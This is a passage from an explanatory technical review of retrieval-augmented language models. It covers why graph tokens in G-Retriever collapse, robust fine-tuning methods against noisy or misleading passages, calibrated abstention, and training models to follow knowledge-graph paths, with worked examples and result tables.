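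One possible reason is training speed. The training algorithm moves each trained number by roughly the learning rate at every step, which in these experiments was at most 0.00001. Each coordinate of a directly trained vector therefore changes by about that much. When a projector produces the vector, each coordinate depends on 2,048 weights in the last layer, each multiplied by a value near 0.5. If all these weights move in the helpful direction, the coordinate changes by 2,048 × 0.5 × 0.00001, or about 0.01, which is a thousand times as much. All the controls used the same training schedule, so nobody tested whether a higher learning rate would have helped the ten vectors. Zhu and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for their virtual tokens. If this explanation is right, comparisons with graph tokens have made ordinary prompt tuning look worse than it is.

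### How the tokens become alike

The graph encoder's own output varies a good deal between questions, with average cosines of 0.42 to 0.69. The differences disappear in the projector. For inputs near zero, the sigmoid function is approximately:

σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4

Inputs of −0.2 and 0.2, for example, become 0.45 and 0.55. All 2,048 values in the projector's middle layer are therefore close to 0.5, whatever the graph, and the differences between graphs shrink to a quarter of their size. When Di Francesco and colleagues gave random inputs to an untrained projector, the outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 or more unless the inputs were unusually large.

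Training doesn't correct this because it rewards only the right answer. The text already contains the facts, so the loss can fall even if the model doesn't use the token. Zhongjian Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument mathematically in another 2026 paper. As Di Francesco and colleagues summarise it, a model that relies mainly on text can be an optimal solution under this kind of loss.

Replacing the sigmoid with GELU, which doesn't push everything towards one half, didn't stop the tokens from collapsing. On ExplaGraphs, they still had a cosine similarity of 0.91 after training, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 73.3%. GraSP's tokens also collapse, even though its projector uses another function centred on zero. Both the projector and the training objective seem to contribute to the collapse.

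### Repairing the tokens

Di Francesco and colleagues tried to make the tokens differ by training in two stages. In the first, they trained the graph encoder without the language model. The encoder receives the question and the graph, and learns to produce a vector that is closer to the sentence embedding of the right answer than to those of about 2,000 other answers. ExplaGraphs has only two possible answers, so there the target is the text of the graph. In the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained a GELU projector for the graph token. They also added a separate constant token to provide the general guidance, so that the graph token no longer had to provide it too.

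The average cosine between graph tokens fell to between 0.10 and 0.20. The effect on the answers varied:

| Model and dataset | G-Retriever | Repaired version | Change with the wrong graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, WebQSP | 70.33 | 69.90 | −1.97 |
| Llama-2-7B, SceneGraphs | 81.35 | 72.50 | −5.30 |
| Llama-2-7B, ExplaGraphs | 85.56 | 85.74 | −1.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, WebQSP | 57.13 | 65.79 | −2.09 |
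| Qwen2.5-3B, SceneGraphs | 76.05 | 72.65 | −6.50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ExplaGraphs | 74.37 | 83.94 | +0.36 |

The last column shows the effect of computing the repaired system's token from a different graph while keeping the question and text correct. Both models clearly used the graph token on SceneGraphs, but both were less accurate there than the original G-Retriever. Neither model used it on ExplaGraphs, so Qwen's gain of almost ten points in accuracy there must have come from something else, perhaps the separate constant token.

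The evidence on WebQSP is borderline. The effect for Qwen just passed the two-point threshold, while the effect for Llama-2 passed it only when the researchers removed the text (−2.27) or trained the encoder without the question (−2.33). They ran many comparisons without adjusting their significance tests, so effects of about two points could easily be chance.

Even a large effect doesn't prove that the token is helpful. With Llama-2 on SceneGraphs, using the wrong graph's token lowered the score by 5.3 points, but using an average token lowered it by only 1.4, so the wrong token hurt performance much more than the right one helped. With Qwen, using an average token lowered the score by 7 points, so the model did rely on information in the right token.

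A token can also help without containing any information from the graph. When Di Francesco and colleagues blanked out all entity names before training, Llama-2 scored 72.7% on WebQSP, the highest of any frozen Llama-2 version they tested there. Replacing these tokens with an average one lowered the score by 6.1 points, so the model was using them. But they mainly reflected the question and a guess at the answer, which the encoder had learned to make in its first stage of training.

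Some of those guesses were memorised. The encoder picked out the right answer about 90% of the time on training questions and 50% on new ones, so the language model learned to rely on a token that was right less often on test questions. When the two stages used different halves of the training questions, Llama-2's accuracy on SceneGraphs rose from 72.5% to about 77%, even though each stage had less data.

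There was also one sign of graph use with the original, collapsed tokens. With Qwen on ExplaGraphs, computing the token from the wrong graph lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, or 25 answers out of 554. But using another question's token lowered it by only 2.2 points. G-Retriever's encoder never receives the question, so these are the same kind of change, and the difference between the two results suggests that much of the 4.5-point drop was chance.

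### A benchmark that is meant to need both

Perhaps the tokens do little because the questions in the datasets can be answered without them. On WebQSP, the answer is usually in the text already. Petkar and colleagues (2026) found that models with only the graph or only the language could match combined systems on existing benchmarks, so they built a new one, CLEGR, whose questions are meant to require reasoning about a graph's structure and text together.

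According to Di Francesco and colleagues, language models with ordinary soft prompts remained competitive on CLEGR with models that had a graph neural network. This makes the older datasets less likely to be the whole explanation. CLEGR's questions may still be easier to answer from text than its designers intended, or the graph networks may have produced useful information that the language models failed to use. Computing the token from the wrong graph, as in the tests on G-Retriever, would help distinguish these possibilities. If accuracy stayed the same, the model wasn't using any information from the token.

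### Would a soft prompt still work with another format?

Neither Di Francesco and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a soft prompt on plain triples and later switches to JSON. Both groups used the same notation for training and testing.

The closest evidence comes from a test in which Zhu and colleagues varied the instruction. They trained their virtual tokens with no written instruction, then tried three different ones between the evidence and the question. Performance stayed about the same each time, whereas a model fine-tuned with LoRA did much worse when the instruction differed from the one in its training. This is encouraging, but an instruction is only one or two sentences, while changing the format would affect all of the evidence.

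If a soft prompt mostly gets the model to answer briefly from the supplied facts, it should work with any readable format. It might transfer less well to other formats if training has also fitted it to a particular layout. For example, G-Retriever's numbered lists require the model to match each number to a name, and a soft prompt trained on them may encourage that kind of lookup, which would be of little use when the facts are written as sentences.

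A direct test would write the same subgraphs in several formats, such as plain triples, template sentences, grouped JSON and G-Retriever's numbered lists. The experimenter would train a separate soft prompt on each format, with the language model frozen, and test every soft prompt on every format. Let s(i, j) be the score of a soft prompt trained on format i and tested on format j, and let s(0, j) be the score of a good written instruction on format j. The share of the benefit that survives the change is:

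[s(i, j) − s(0, j)] / [s(j, j) − s(0, j)]

Suppose a written instruction scores 50% on JSON, a soft prompt trained on JSON scores 60%, and one trained on triples scores 58%. The soft prompt trained on triples keeps 8 of the 10 points gained, or 80%. A negative percentage would mean it does worse than the written instruction. If the soft prompt trained on JSON beats the written instruction by only a point or two, the ratio is too noisy to be useful, and the experimenter should compare the raw scores instead.

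The facts and their order would have to stay the same in every format, and each soft prompt would need several training runs because identical runs of G-Retriever differed by a point. Training one soft prompt on a mixture of formats would also be worthwhile. If it did as well on each format as a soft prompt trained only on that format, a developer could change the format without retraining.

The same design would work for graph tokens. The encoder reads the graph directly, so the token stays the same when the text changes from triples to JSON. If the token carries facts, it should help most with the formats the model reads least accurately. Comparing the token with a learned constant on each format would test this. The experiment should use current models, because all the results above come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may need less guidance on how to answer.

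## How are models fine-tuned to cope with imperfect evidence, and is it still worth doing?

Robust fine-tuning, unlike prompt tuning, changes a model's weights so that it can answer correctly even when the passages in its prompt are useless or misleading. For models with up to about 14 billion parameters, this usually raises benchmark scores, but much of the gain seems to come from learning what a particular dataset's answers look like. Elaborate training examples help only slightly more than simple ones. Several methods from 2026 gain a few more points by changing how the model processes evidence, though their developers tested them only on fairly small models.

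### One question, three passages

The best-known method is RetRobust, which Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. One of their examples is the question "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?", about an American soap opera. Llama-2-13B correctly answered Steve Burton from memory, but answered incorrectly when a search returned a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett.

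A developer could turn this question into three training examples (the relevant and unrelated passages here are made up):

| Passage | Text placed before the question | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Steve Burton plays Jason Morgan in General Hospital. | Steve Burton |
| Misleading | Jason Gerhardt is an American actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. | Steve Burton |
| Unrelated | Mike Tyson is a former heavyweight boxing champion. | Steve Burton |

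The answer is the same each time. The model can copy it from the relevant passage, but with the other two it has to ignore the passage and rely on its parametric knowledge. Yang and colleagues used nearly the same pairing to make a model ignore changes of style.

RetRobust selects each training passage at random, without checking whether it contains the answer. The passage is equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result, or a result for another question. Training then raises the log-probability of the right answer, as in prompt tuning.

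Suppose the model gives "Steve Burton" a probability of 0.9 with the relevant passage, 0.2 with the misleading one and 0.6 with the unrelated one. The losses are 0.11, 1.61 and 0.51, so the misleading passage has the most influence on training.

Training on multi-hop questions takes more work because the model also has to learn the intermediate questions and answers. Yoran and colleagues had GPT-3 write these steps. For one dataset, they kept only the steps that contained the known intermediate answers. For another, which had no such answers, they sampled five sets of steps per question and kept one only if all five led to the right final answer.

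### What the mixture of passages achieved

Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and tested it on 500 others. With the top Google result in the prompt, it scored 45.7% on exact match, while the best result from a prompted Llama-2-70B was 42.4%. Without retrieval, the larger model scored higher, 38.4% to 34.1%. They conclude that size alone doesn't make a model good at using retrieved text. But the 3.3-point lead is only about 16 questions, and the smaller model could also have learned what the dataset's answers look like from its 1,000 training examples.

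A better test of the mixture compares it with other ways of training the same model. The table gives RetRobust's lead in points, averaged over three datasets:

| Passage at test time | Lead over training without passages | Lead over training on top results only |
|---|---|---|
| Top search result | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Low-ranked result | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Random passage | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Adding bad passages to the training data therefore helped only when the test passages were random. A working search engine seldom returns passages unrelated to the question, so in practice training on its top results would have done almost as well.

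Bad passages also cause errors in different ways. Yoran and colleagues examined Natural Questions items that the untuned model answered correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. The wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked result, but only 37% of the time when it was random. Unrelated text can therefore cause an error without suggesting the wrong answer.

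### Harder noise and written explanations

Later methods changed the training examples or the loss function. In *RAFT* (2024), Zhang, Patil and colleagues mixed the document containing the answer with distractors in some examples and left it out of others. They trained the model to write reasoning that quotes the supporting sentence before giving the answer.

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) concentrated on whichever passage gives the model the most trouble. Their method, RAAT, uses one good passage and three noisy ones at each step. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, give its loss as:

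L = L(max) + w (L(max) − L(min))²

L(max) is the highest loss among the passages, L(min) is the lowest, and w is a constant. For the three passages above, with w = 0.1, the loss is 1.61 + 0.1 × 1.50², or about 1.84. The squared term pushes the model to do equally well with every passage. One weakness is that the term also shrinks if the model gets worse with the good passage, so training partly rewards that decline.

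Ding and colleagues also tested a loss called IRM, which adds up the losses for all the passages and penalises their variance. In the example, the IRM loss is 2.23 + 0.40β, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the sum still includes the loss on the good passage, training puts more pressure on the model to keep doing well on it.

*InstructRAG* (2024), by Wei, Chen and Meng, replaces the short answer with an explanation of how the evidence leads to it. The model writes these explanations itself after seeing the right answer. For the misleading passage above, one might read: "This passage is about an actor called Jason, not the actor who plays Jason. Steve Burton plays the role."

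Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) later tested the developers' released InstructRAG and RetRobust models in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, and neither did well. InstructRAG averaged 60.1% over seven datasets, the same as an untuned Llama 3 8B. It gained 2.3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the multi-hop dataset in its training, and lost 1.6 on Natural Questions. RetRobust averaged 56.1%, compared with 59.9% for the untuned Llama-2-13B. Some of RetRobust's loss may come from scoring. If a reply counts as correct whenever it contains the answer, a model trained to give one short answer has fewer chances to include it than a model that writes longer replies.

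### Changing the attention rule

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning can hardly filter out noise and make good use of evidence at the same time. They also doubt that retrievers can do the filtering, and give the example "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" To identify "exhausted" as relevant, a model has to connect it with the Bob it describes and with "Bob" and "feel" in the question. Attention compares tokens only in pairs, so combining three or more takes several layers, and retrievers tend to be small. However, the claim that small multi-layer models can't do this relies on an unproven conjecture.

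Their argument about fine-tuning starts from the score that an attention head computes for two tokens, xᵢᵀWxⱼ. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, which adds xᵢᵀΔWxⱼ to each score. Ideally, this addition would remove the weight on useless tokens and keep the weights on useful tokens in their original proportions.

Cutting a token's weight to a hundredth, relative to the others, means lowering its score by ln 100, or about 4.6. But to keep the weights of useful tokens within a fraction ε of the ideal, the amounts that the matrix ΔW adds to their scores can differ by at most about ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is 0.05 for ε = 5%. ΔW must therefore change the scores of useless tokens very differently from those of useful ones, while changing the scores of all the useful tokens by nearly the same amount.

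Liu and colleagues pass the addition, u, through a function before adding it to the score:

- if u ≥ 0, g(u) is the larger of ξ tanh(u) and u
- if u < 0, g(u) is the smaller of ξ tanh(u) and u

Here tanh is a curve that rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1, and ξ is a constant. With ξ = 3, the function gives:

| u | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(u) | −2.28 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 2.28 | 2.89 | 4.00 |

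The function widens the gap between useless and useful tokens and narrows the differences among useful ones. For example, values of −0.5 and 0.5 end up 2.8 apart instead of 1, while values of 1 and 2 end up 0.6 apart. Training starts with ξ at zero, which is the same as ordinary fine-tuning, and raises it gradually.

In the main test, each prompt contained the documents with the answer and three noisy ones. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.2% without training, 72.0% with LoRA and 74.2% with the new rule. With five passages from a real retriever, and no guarantee that they held the answer, the averages were:

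| Model | Untuned | LoRA | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.2 | 36.6 | 39.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5 | 44.1 | 45.7 |

The gain is consistent, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of the improvement that the theory suggests should be difficult. This may be because the theory treats a single attention head. Liu and colleagues accept that different heads could ideally divide the work, but they doubt fine-tuning can change a model that much without making it forget other things. Kukreja and colleagues recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to distractors by blocking about ten heads, so changing a few heads may be enough.

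In the same experiments, putting the question before the documents instead of after them raised scores without any training, by about 4 points on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 3 for GPT-4o. This order lets the model take the question into account while it processes the documents.

### Training selected neurons

Lee and colleagues argue that coping with bad evidence takes two skills that developers should train separately. When the passages are useless, the model should extract nothing from them, and when they are mixed, it should pick out the useful part. Their method, NeuRIT, starts by looking for the neurons (single units in the feed-forward layers) that matter most in each case:

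1. They ran Llama 3 8B on about 400 HotpotQA questions, once with the question alone, once with a relevant passage and once with an irrelevant one.
2. They scored each neuron by how much the passage changed its activity and how strongly that change affected the probability of the answer.
3. They kept 100 neurons for relevant passages, 100 for irrelevant ones and 30 that responded to both.
4. They showed the model irrelevant passages and trained only the 100 neurons for such passages, so that the model would end its reply at once.
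5. They then trained all 230 neurons, plus three whole layers where the neurons for irrelevant passages were densest, to summarise the relevant evidence. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the summaries to learn from.

NeuRIT averaged 66.3% over the seven datasets, against 60.1% for the untuned model and 64.2% for PA-RAG, the strongest rival. Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the method and tested the results on five datasets:

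| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 62.1 |
| Step 4 only | 61.2 |
| LoRA, trained on the same summaries | 62.3 |
| Full method, with layers chosen from random neurons | 63.7 |
| Full method, but only whole layers trained in step 5 | 68.2 |
| Full method | 68.5 |

Training individual neurons in step 5 added only 0.3 points. The choice of layers mattered much more, but the chosen layers were just the last three of the model's 32 (numbers 29 to 31). Perhaps a developer could train those three layers and skip the search for neurons, though a direct comparison would be needed to confirm this.

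The method also helped other models, though usually by less. It added 1.5 points for Mistral 7B, 2.6 for Qwen2.5 14B, 2.8 for Qwen3 8B and 5.7 for the older Llama-2-13B.

### Giving the model the retriever's scores

A retriever gives every passage a relevance score, but the language model normally never receives it. In *OpenDecoder*, Mo, Su and colleagues (2026) build these scores into attention:

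softmax(S · QKᵀ / √d) V

Without S, this is the standard attention formula, in which QKᵀ contains the raw scores between tokens. S multiplies each raw score by the relevance of the passage it belongs to. The relevance scores are first divided by the highest one, so 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 become 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The question and the instructions always get a score of 1. The full system also uses relevance scores from a second model and an estimate of how hard the question is. In training, half of the ten passages are less relevant or irrelevant, and their order is random.

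This design has two odd consequences. Relevance scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 also become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the best passage gets full weight even when every passage is useless. Mo and colleagues instead describe the question and instructions gaining weight in such cases. The second problem is that multiplying a negative raw score by a low relevance raises it. A score of −4 with a relevance of 0.25 becomes −1, so the irrelevant passage gets more attention. Training may teach the model to work around both problems.

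Mo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on five datasets with ordinary search results, with half of the results replaced by worse ones, and with only irrelevant passages. RbFT is an earlier robust fine-tuning method that trains a model to detect bad passages and extract useful content. Each cell gives F1, then the score that they call exact match:

| Passages | Untuned | Plain fine-tuning | RbFT | OpenDecoder |
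|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.4 / 29.2 | 29.7 / 28.2 | 34.2 / 31.3 | 34.9 / 32.0 |
| Half replaced | 14.6 / 28.5 | 30.0 / 28.1 | 32.1 / 28.7 | 34.2 / 30.8 |
| All irrelevant | 5.6 / 12.6 | 22.8 / 20.7 | 25.5 / 21.9 | 27.7 / 23.9 |

Under the usual definitions, exact match can't be higher than F1, because an identical answer also has an F1 of 1. In the untuned scores it is higher, so "exact match" here must mean something more lenient, probably that the reply contains the answer. By that measure, plain fine-tuning made the model slightly worse on ordinary search results, even though F1 rose by 12 points, so the rise in F1 must come mostly from shorter replies.

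Fine-tuning improved both scores when every passage was irrelevant, so it did make the model more robust in that case. OpenDecoder's lead over RbFT was largest there, but it was less than a point on ordinary results.

### Filtering evidence outside the prompt

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, keep the language model frozen and never put the retrieved text in the prompt. A separate encoder turns each token of three passages into a vector, and a gate gives each token a weight between 0 and 1:

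γⱼ = σ(w · [cⱼ; h] + a)

Here cⱼ is the vector for token j, h is the language model's own vector for the last token of the prompt, and w and a are learned. The system multiplies each γⱼ by a second weight that depends only on the token's position, adds up the weighted vectors, normalises and scales the total, and adds it to h. This compresses up to 768 tokens of evidence into one vector. Training penalises high gate values, which encourages the system to use few tokens.

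When Chen and colleagues trained ReFilter on each dataset's own questions, Llama 3 8B averaged an F1 of 36.9% over four datasets, compared with 30.3% for ordinary RAG, which puts the passages in the prompt as text and needs no training. Qwen2.5 14B averaged 37.1%, compared with 34.3%. When they trained ReFilter on general data instead, Llama still beat ordinary RAG, with 33.3%, but Qwen did no better than ordinary RAG, with 34.2%.

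ReFilter's scores also fell less than those of rival systems when Chen and colleagues replaced a third or two thirds of the retrieved text with irrelevant medical text. They attribute this to good filtering, but the scores of a system that mostly ignored its evidence would also fall very little. A system can mostly ignore its evidence without anyone noticing, as happened with the tokens in G-Retriever. Removing ReFilter's gate, the part that depends on the question, lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's average score by only 0.8 points and raised its HotpotQA score by 3.3. Replacing all the evidence with evidence for another question would show how much the model uses it. Chen and colleagues also did not compare ReFilter with a robustly fine-tuned model, so it is unclear whether ReFilter improves on one.

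### The case for simple training

Ding and colleagues question whether complicated robust training is still necessary. They fine-tuned four models in several ways and tested them on HotpotQA, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, a small set of factual questions. Most versions differed only in the passage that went with each training question. The table gives average exact match, with five retrieved passages in the test prompt:

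| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| A passage with the answer, if found | 39.3 | 46.0 | 38.7 | 40.8 |
| The top search result | 41.7 | 49.2 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| RetRobust's mixture | 40.7 | 47.8 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| A random pick from the search results | 41.1 | 48.3 | 39.4 | 40.7 |
| A passage for another question | 39.8 | 45.9 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
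| RAAT | 40.6 | 44.3 | – | – |
| IRM | 46.7 | 46.9 | 37.7 | 40.6 |

They also tried dropping every question whose answer the search had missed. This strategy did worst with all four models, perhaps because it left fewer training examples.

The results clearly favour simple training. Training on the top search result worked best for Llama 3 and came within a point of the best for both Qwen models. Even training on a passage for another question raised Llama 3's score by 11 points. Such a passage can't teach a model to find answers in evidence, so most of that gain probably came from learning to reply with a short name. Llama-2's untuned score of 2.2% has a similar explanation, since its F1 was much higher, at 14.1%.

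The evidence that these choices matter less as models improve is weaker. Ding and colleagues point to TriviaQA, where the gap between the best and worst of four passage choices fell from 7.4 points with Llama-2 to 2.5 with Llama 3. But averaged over all four datasets, the gap between the five passage choices in the table rose from 2.3 points to 3.3. The rise comes from WebQuestions, which has only 278 test questions, and without it the gap falls from 3.1 to 2.3. For the two Qwen models it was 1.8 and 1.6. The clearest change is in IRM, which led by 5 points with Llama-2 and trailed the best method by 2 with Llama 3.

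Ding and colleagues also compared four choices of training passages on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On Natural Questions, the gap between the best and worst choice was small and showed no steady trend with model size. It was about 3 points for the smallest model, 0.7 at 3 billion parameters, 2.3 for Llama 3 70B and 1.1 for Qwen2.5 72B. They give no untuned scores for the large models, so these results can help a developer choose training passages but not decide whether to fine-tune a large model.

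### How much of the gain carries over?

The same experiments include a test that separates general skill from familiarity with a dataset. Ding and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA and tested it on the other three sets of questions. With the top search result as the training passage, exact match was:

| Test questions | Untuned | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
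| Natural Questions | 30.0 | 44.4 | 34.3 |
| WebQuestions | 27.0 | 54.7 | 30.2 |
| TriviaQA | 58.8 | 60.8 | 62.2 |

About 3 or 4 points of the gain carried over to each new dataset. The rest of the large gains on Natural Questions and WebQuestions depended on training with questions from the same source. A company whose users ask similar questions every day could get the full gain, but a general-purpose assistant would probably improve by only the 3 or 4 points.

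The gains reported in 2026 are similar in size. The new attention rule beat LoRA by 1.6 to 2.6 points with real retrieval, and OpenDecoder beat plain fine-tuning by 3.8 points on the more lenient score. NeuRIT's 6-point lead over LoRA on the same summaries is larger, but it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model. The results from Ding and colleagues don't rule out such gains, because they mostly varied the training passages, whereas these methods change how the model processes evidence. Mo and colleagues even report that OpenDecoder's advantage grew with model size and was unreliable at 1.5 billion parameters. But the main results in the four papers all come from models with at most 14 billion parameters.

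A comparison in the experiments of Liu and colleagues suggests what happens with stronger models. All the models below had the right documents in the prompt, along with three noisy ones, and the question came first:

| Model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new attention rule | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 70.2 |

Switching to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, improved results nearly as much as fine-tuning the small model. The tuned models had also trained on questions from each dataset, which may explain their remaining lead. Canedo's results with unrelated triples also suggest that the strongest models may gain little from robust fine-tuning.

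Fine-tuning is still worth doing for a small model that a developer has to run privately or cheaply, especially if the questions are predictable. A sensible starting point is ordinary fine-tuning on the passages that the real retriever returns, including its mistakes. The developer should also check whether the model has lost other abilities. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, LoRA training for RAG nearly halved a model's score on school maths problems.

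### When should a tuned model decline to answer?

The basic method trains a model to answer from memory whenever the passage is useless. This works only if the model knows the answer. Otherwise, training rewards guessing. Yoran and colleagues tried to prevent this by dropping single-hop questions that GPT-3 could not answer. But GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and may know things that a 13-billion-parameter Llama doesn't, so it would be safer to test the model being trained.

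Memory can also be out of date. If the producers of General Hospital gave the role of Jason to another actor, a model trained to trust its memory over a poor passage would keep naming the old one. A more careful set of training examples would vary the answer to learn:

| Does the passage contain the answer? | Does the model know it? | What to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | The answer |
| No | Yes, and it is unlikely to change | The answer, marked as coming from memory |
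| No | No, or it may have changed | A statement that the evidence is insufficient |

A company that needs every answer to come from its own records would use the last row whenever the passage lacks the answer.

NeuRIT comes closest to training a model to abstain. Teaching the model to end its reply when the passages were irrelevant, without the second stage, left it 0.9 points below the untuned model. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had learned to suppress useful evidence too. The full method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 25.8% on Natural Questions items for which the retrieved passages lacked the answer. But this test counts only correct answers, so it can't show whether the model learned when to abstain.

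A separate program can instead check whether a retrieved passage supports the answer. Yoran and colleagues used a small model that predicts whether one text follows from another. When a passage failed this check, their system discarded it and answered without retrieval, though it could have declined to answer instead. The check stopped retrieval from doing harm, but it also threw away useful passages. They examined 25 cases per dataset in which the check had rejected a passage that led to a right answer, and in about half of them the passage did support the answer.

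The model's own confidence is another possible signal. Ding and colleagues measured it as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. On HotpotQA, untuned Llama 3 8B averaged 97.5% for right answers and 91.3% for wrong ones. After training on randomly chosen search results, it averaged 96.5% and 83.6%. They cite the first pair of figures as a sign that stronger models need less training. But fine-tuning doubled the gap, which favours it if a system has to decide when to abstain.

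These percentages are not the chance that an answer is right, since even wrong answers averaged 84%. A developer would have to estimate that chance, p, by checking how often answers with a similar confidence turn out to be correct on questions kept out of training. If a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c, the model should answer when:

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50% if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, and 80% if the penalty is four times the reward.

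The choice of score can decide which model looks better. Suppose the retrieved passages lack the answers to 100 questions. One model answers every question and gets 26 right. Another answers 30, gets 20 right and declines the other 70. The first model has the higher accuracy, 26% to 20%. But if each wrong answer loses one point (c = 1), the first model scores 26 − 74 = −48 and the second scores 20 − 10 = 10.

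## What do models learn from training on graph evidence, and does it carry over to other formats?

Training on a knowledge graph can teach a model which links to follow and how to read what it finds, and it has made small models very accurate on graph questions. It is less clear how much of this skill depends on the notation used in training. The most detailed evidence comes from graph-algorithm problems, such as finding shortest paths. Training greatly raised scores on these problems, but much of the gain often disappeared when experimenters wrote the same graphs in an unfamiliar way.

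### Learning which paths to follow

Reasoning on Graphs (Luo et al., 2024) is an early example. A fine-tuned Llama-2 7B reads the question and writes relation paths that might lead to the answer, such as "born in → capital of" for the question about Marie Curie. Software follows those paths through the graph, and a language model uses the results to answer the question.

Training a model to write paths requires examples of good ones, but developers often have only the answers. They usually treat paths from the question's entity to the answer as correct. Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward on Path* that some of these paths reach the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, if the question is which country Marie Curie was born in, a "nationality" link may also lead to Poland. A model trained on that path could learn to answer birthplace questions with nationalities, which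 would be wrong for many people born abroad.

In *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose the training paths. For each question, they collected the shortest paths to the answers, along with facts directly attached to the question's entities and to the answers. On GrailQA, a varied set of questions over Freebase, this gave an average of 275 candidates per question and a maximum of almost 99,000. Merging redundant paths cut the average to about 14 and the maximum to 137. The language model then picked the paths that together gave enough evidence for the answer, and they trained the retriever on the triples in those paths.

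When a new question arrives, their software also joins the retrieved triples into chains before a frozen model answers. The table compares the triple-based version of their system with SubgraphRAG, which supplies plain triples. The scores are Hit@1 on subsets of the two datasets:

| Answering model | WebQSP, SubgraphRAG | WebQSP, Zou and colleagues | ComplexWebQuestions, SubgraphRAG | ComplexWebQuestions, Zou and colleagues |
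|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0 | 88.2 | 66.6 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 89.0 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

The gain is clearer on ComplexWebQuestions, whose longer paths create more opportunities for bad training examples. But the retriever's training and the arrangement of the triples both changed, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Gao and colleagues avoid the cost of asking a large model about every training question. They train a small model to give each path z a score s(z), and they put all the paths that reach the same answer into one group. Training then tries to raise the prediction for the whole group:

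ŷ = Σ w(z) σ(s(z)), where w(z) = exp(s(z)) / Σ exp(s(z))

Suppose "born in → capital of" scores 2 and "nationality" scores 0. Their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and ŷ is 0.84. One good path is enough to give the group a high ŷ, so training doesn't have to treat "nationality" as correct too. A separate penalty lowers a path's score according to the share of its results that are wrong. If the graph lists Marie Curie as both Polish and French, half the results of "nationality" are wrong. The scores then guide the training of a model that writes paths. Gao and colleagues report an F1 at least 2.6% higher than methods that treat every path to the answer as correct.

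### Learning to search by trial and error

Reasoning on Graphs commits to its paths before it looks at the graph. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced KG-R1, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters that instead explores the graph one step at a time. Over at most five turns, it can request the relations that lead into or out of an entity, and follow a relation forwards or backwards to the entities at the other end.

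One published episode starts from a question about the names of Victoria Beckham's children:

1. The model requests the relations that lead out of Victoria Beckham. The list it receives includes "people.person.children".
2. It follows that relation and receives four names.
3. To check them, it requests the relations that lead into one of the children, Brooklyn.
4. It follows the "children" relation backwards from Brooklyn and receives David and Victoria Beckham.
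5. It answers with all four names, which is correct.

The search results are lists of relations or entities, not complete triples. For the running example, two searches might return this:

```
Tail relations for entity "Marie Curie":
people.person.place_of_birth, people.person.nationality

Tail entities for relation "people.person.place_of_birth":
Warsaw
```

During training, KG-R1 makes 16 attempts at each question. A program scores each turn t and each whole attempt:

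- r(t) = 0.5 × (correct format) + 0.5 × (valid search with results) + 0.5 × (correct format of the final answer)
- R = (correct answer) + (an accepted answer appeared in the search results)
- G(t) = r(t) + λR

The constant λ sets how much the outcome counts. With λ = 1, a valid search earns 1 + 2 = 3 if the attempt finds the answer and gives it, but 2 if the attempt finds the answer and gives a wrong one. From each turn's reward, the software subtracts the average reward over all turns in the 16 attempts, then divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the search in the successful attempt gets +1, and training makes the model more likely to repeat it. This way of comparing attempts is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

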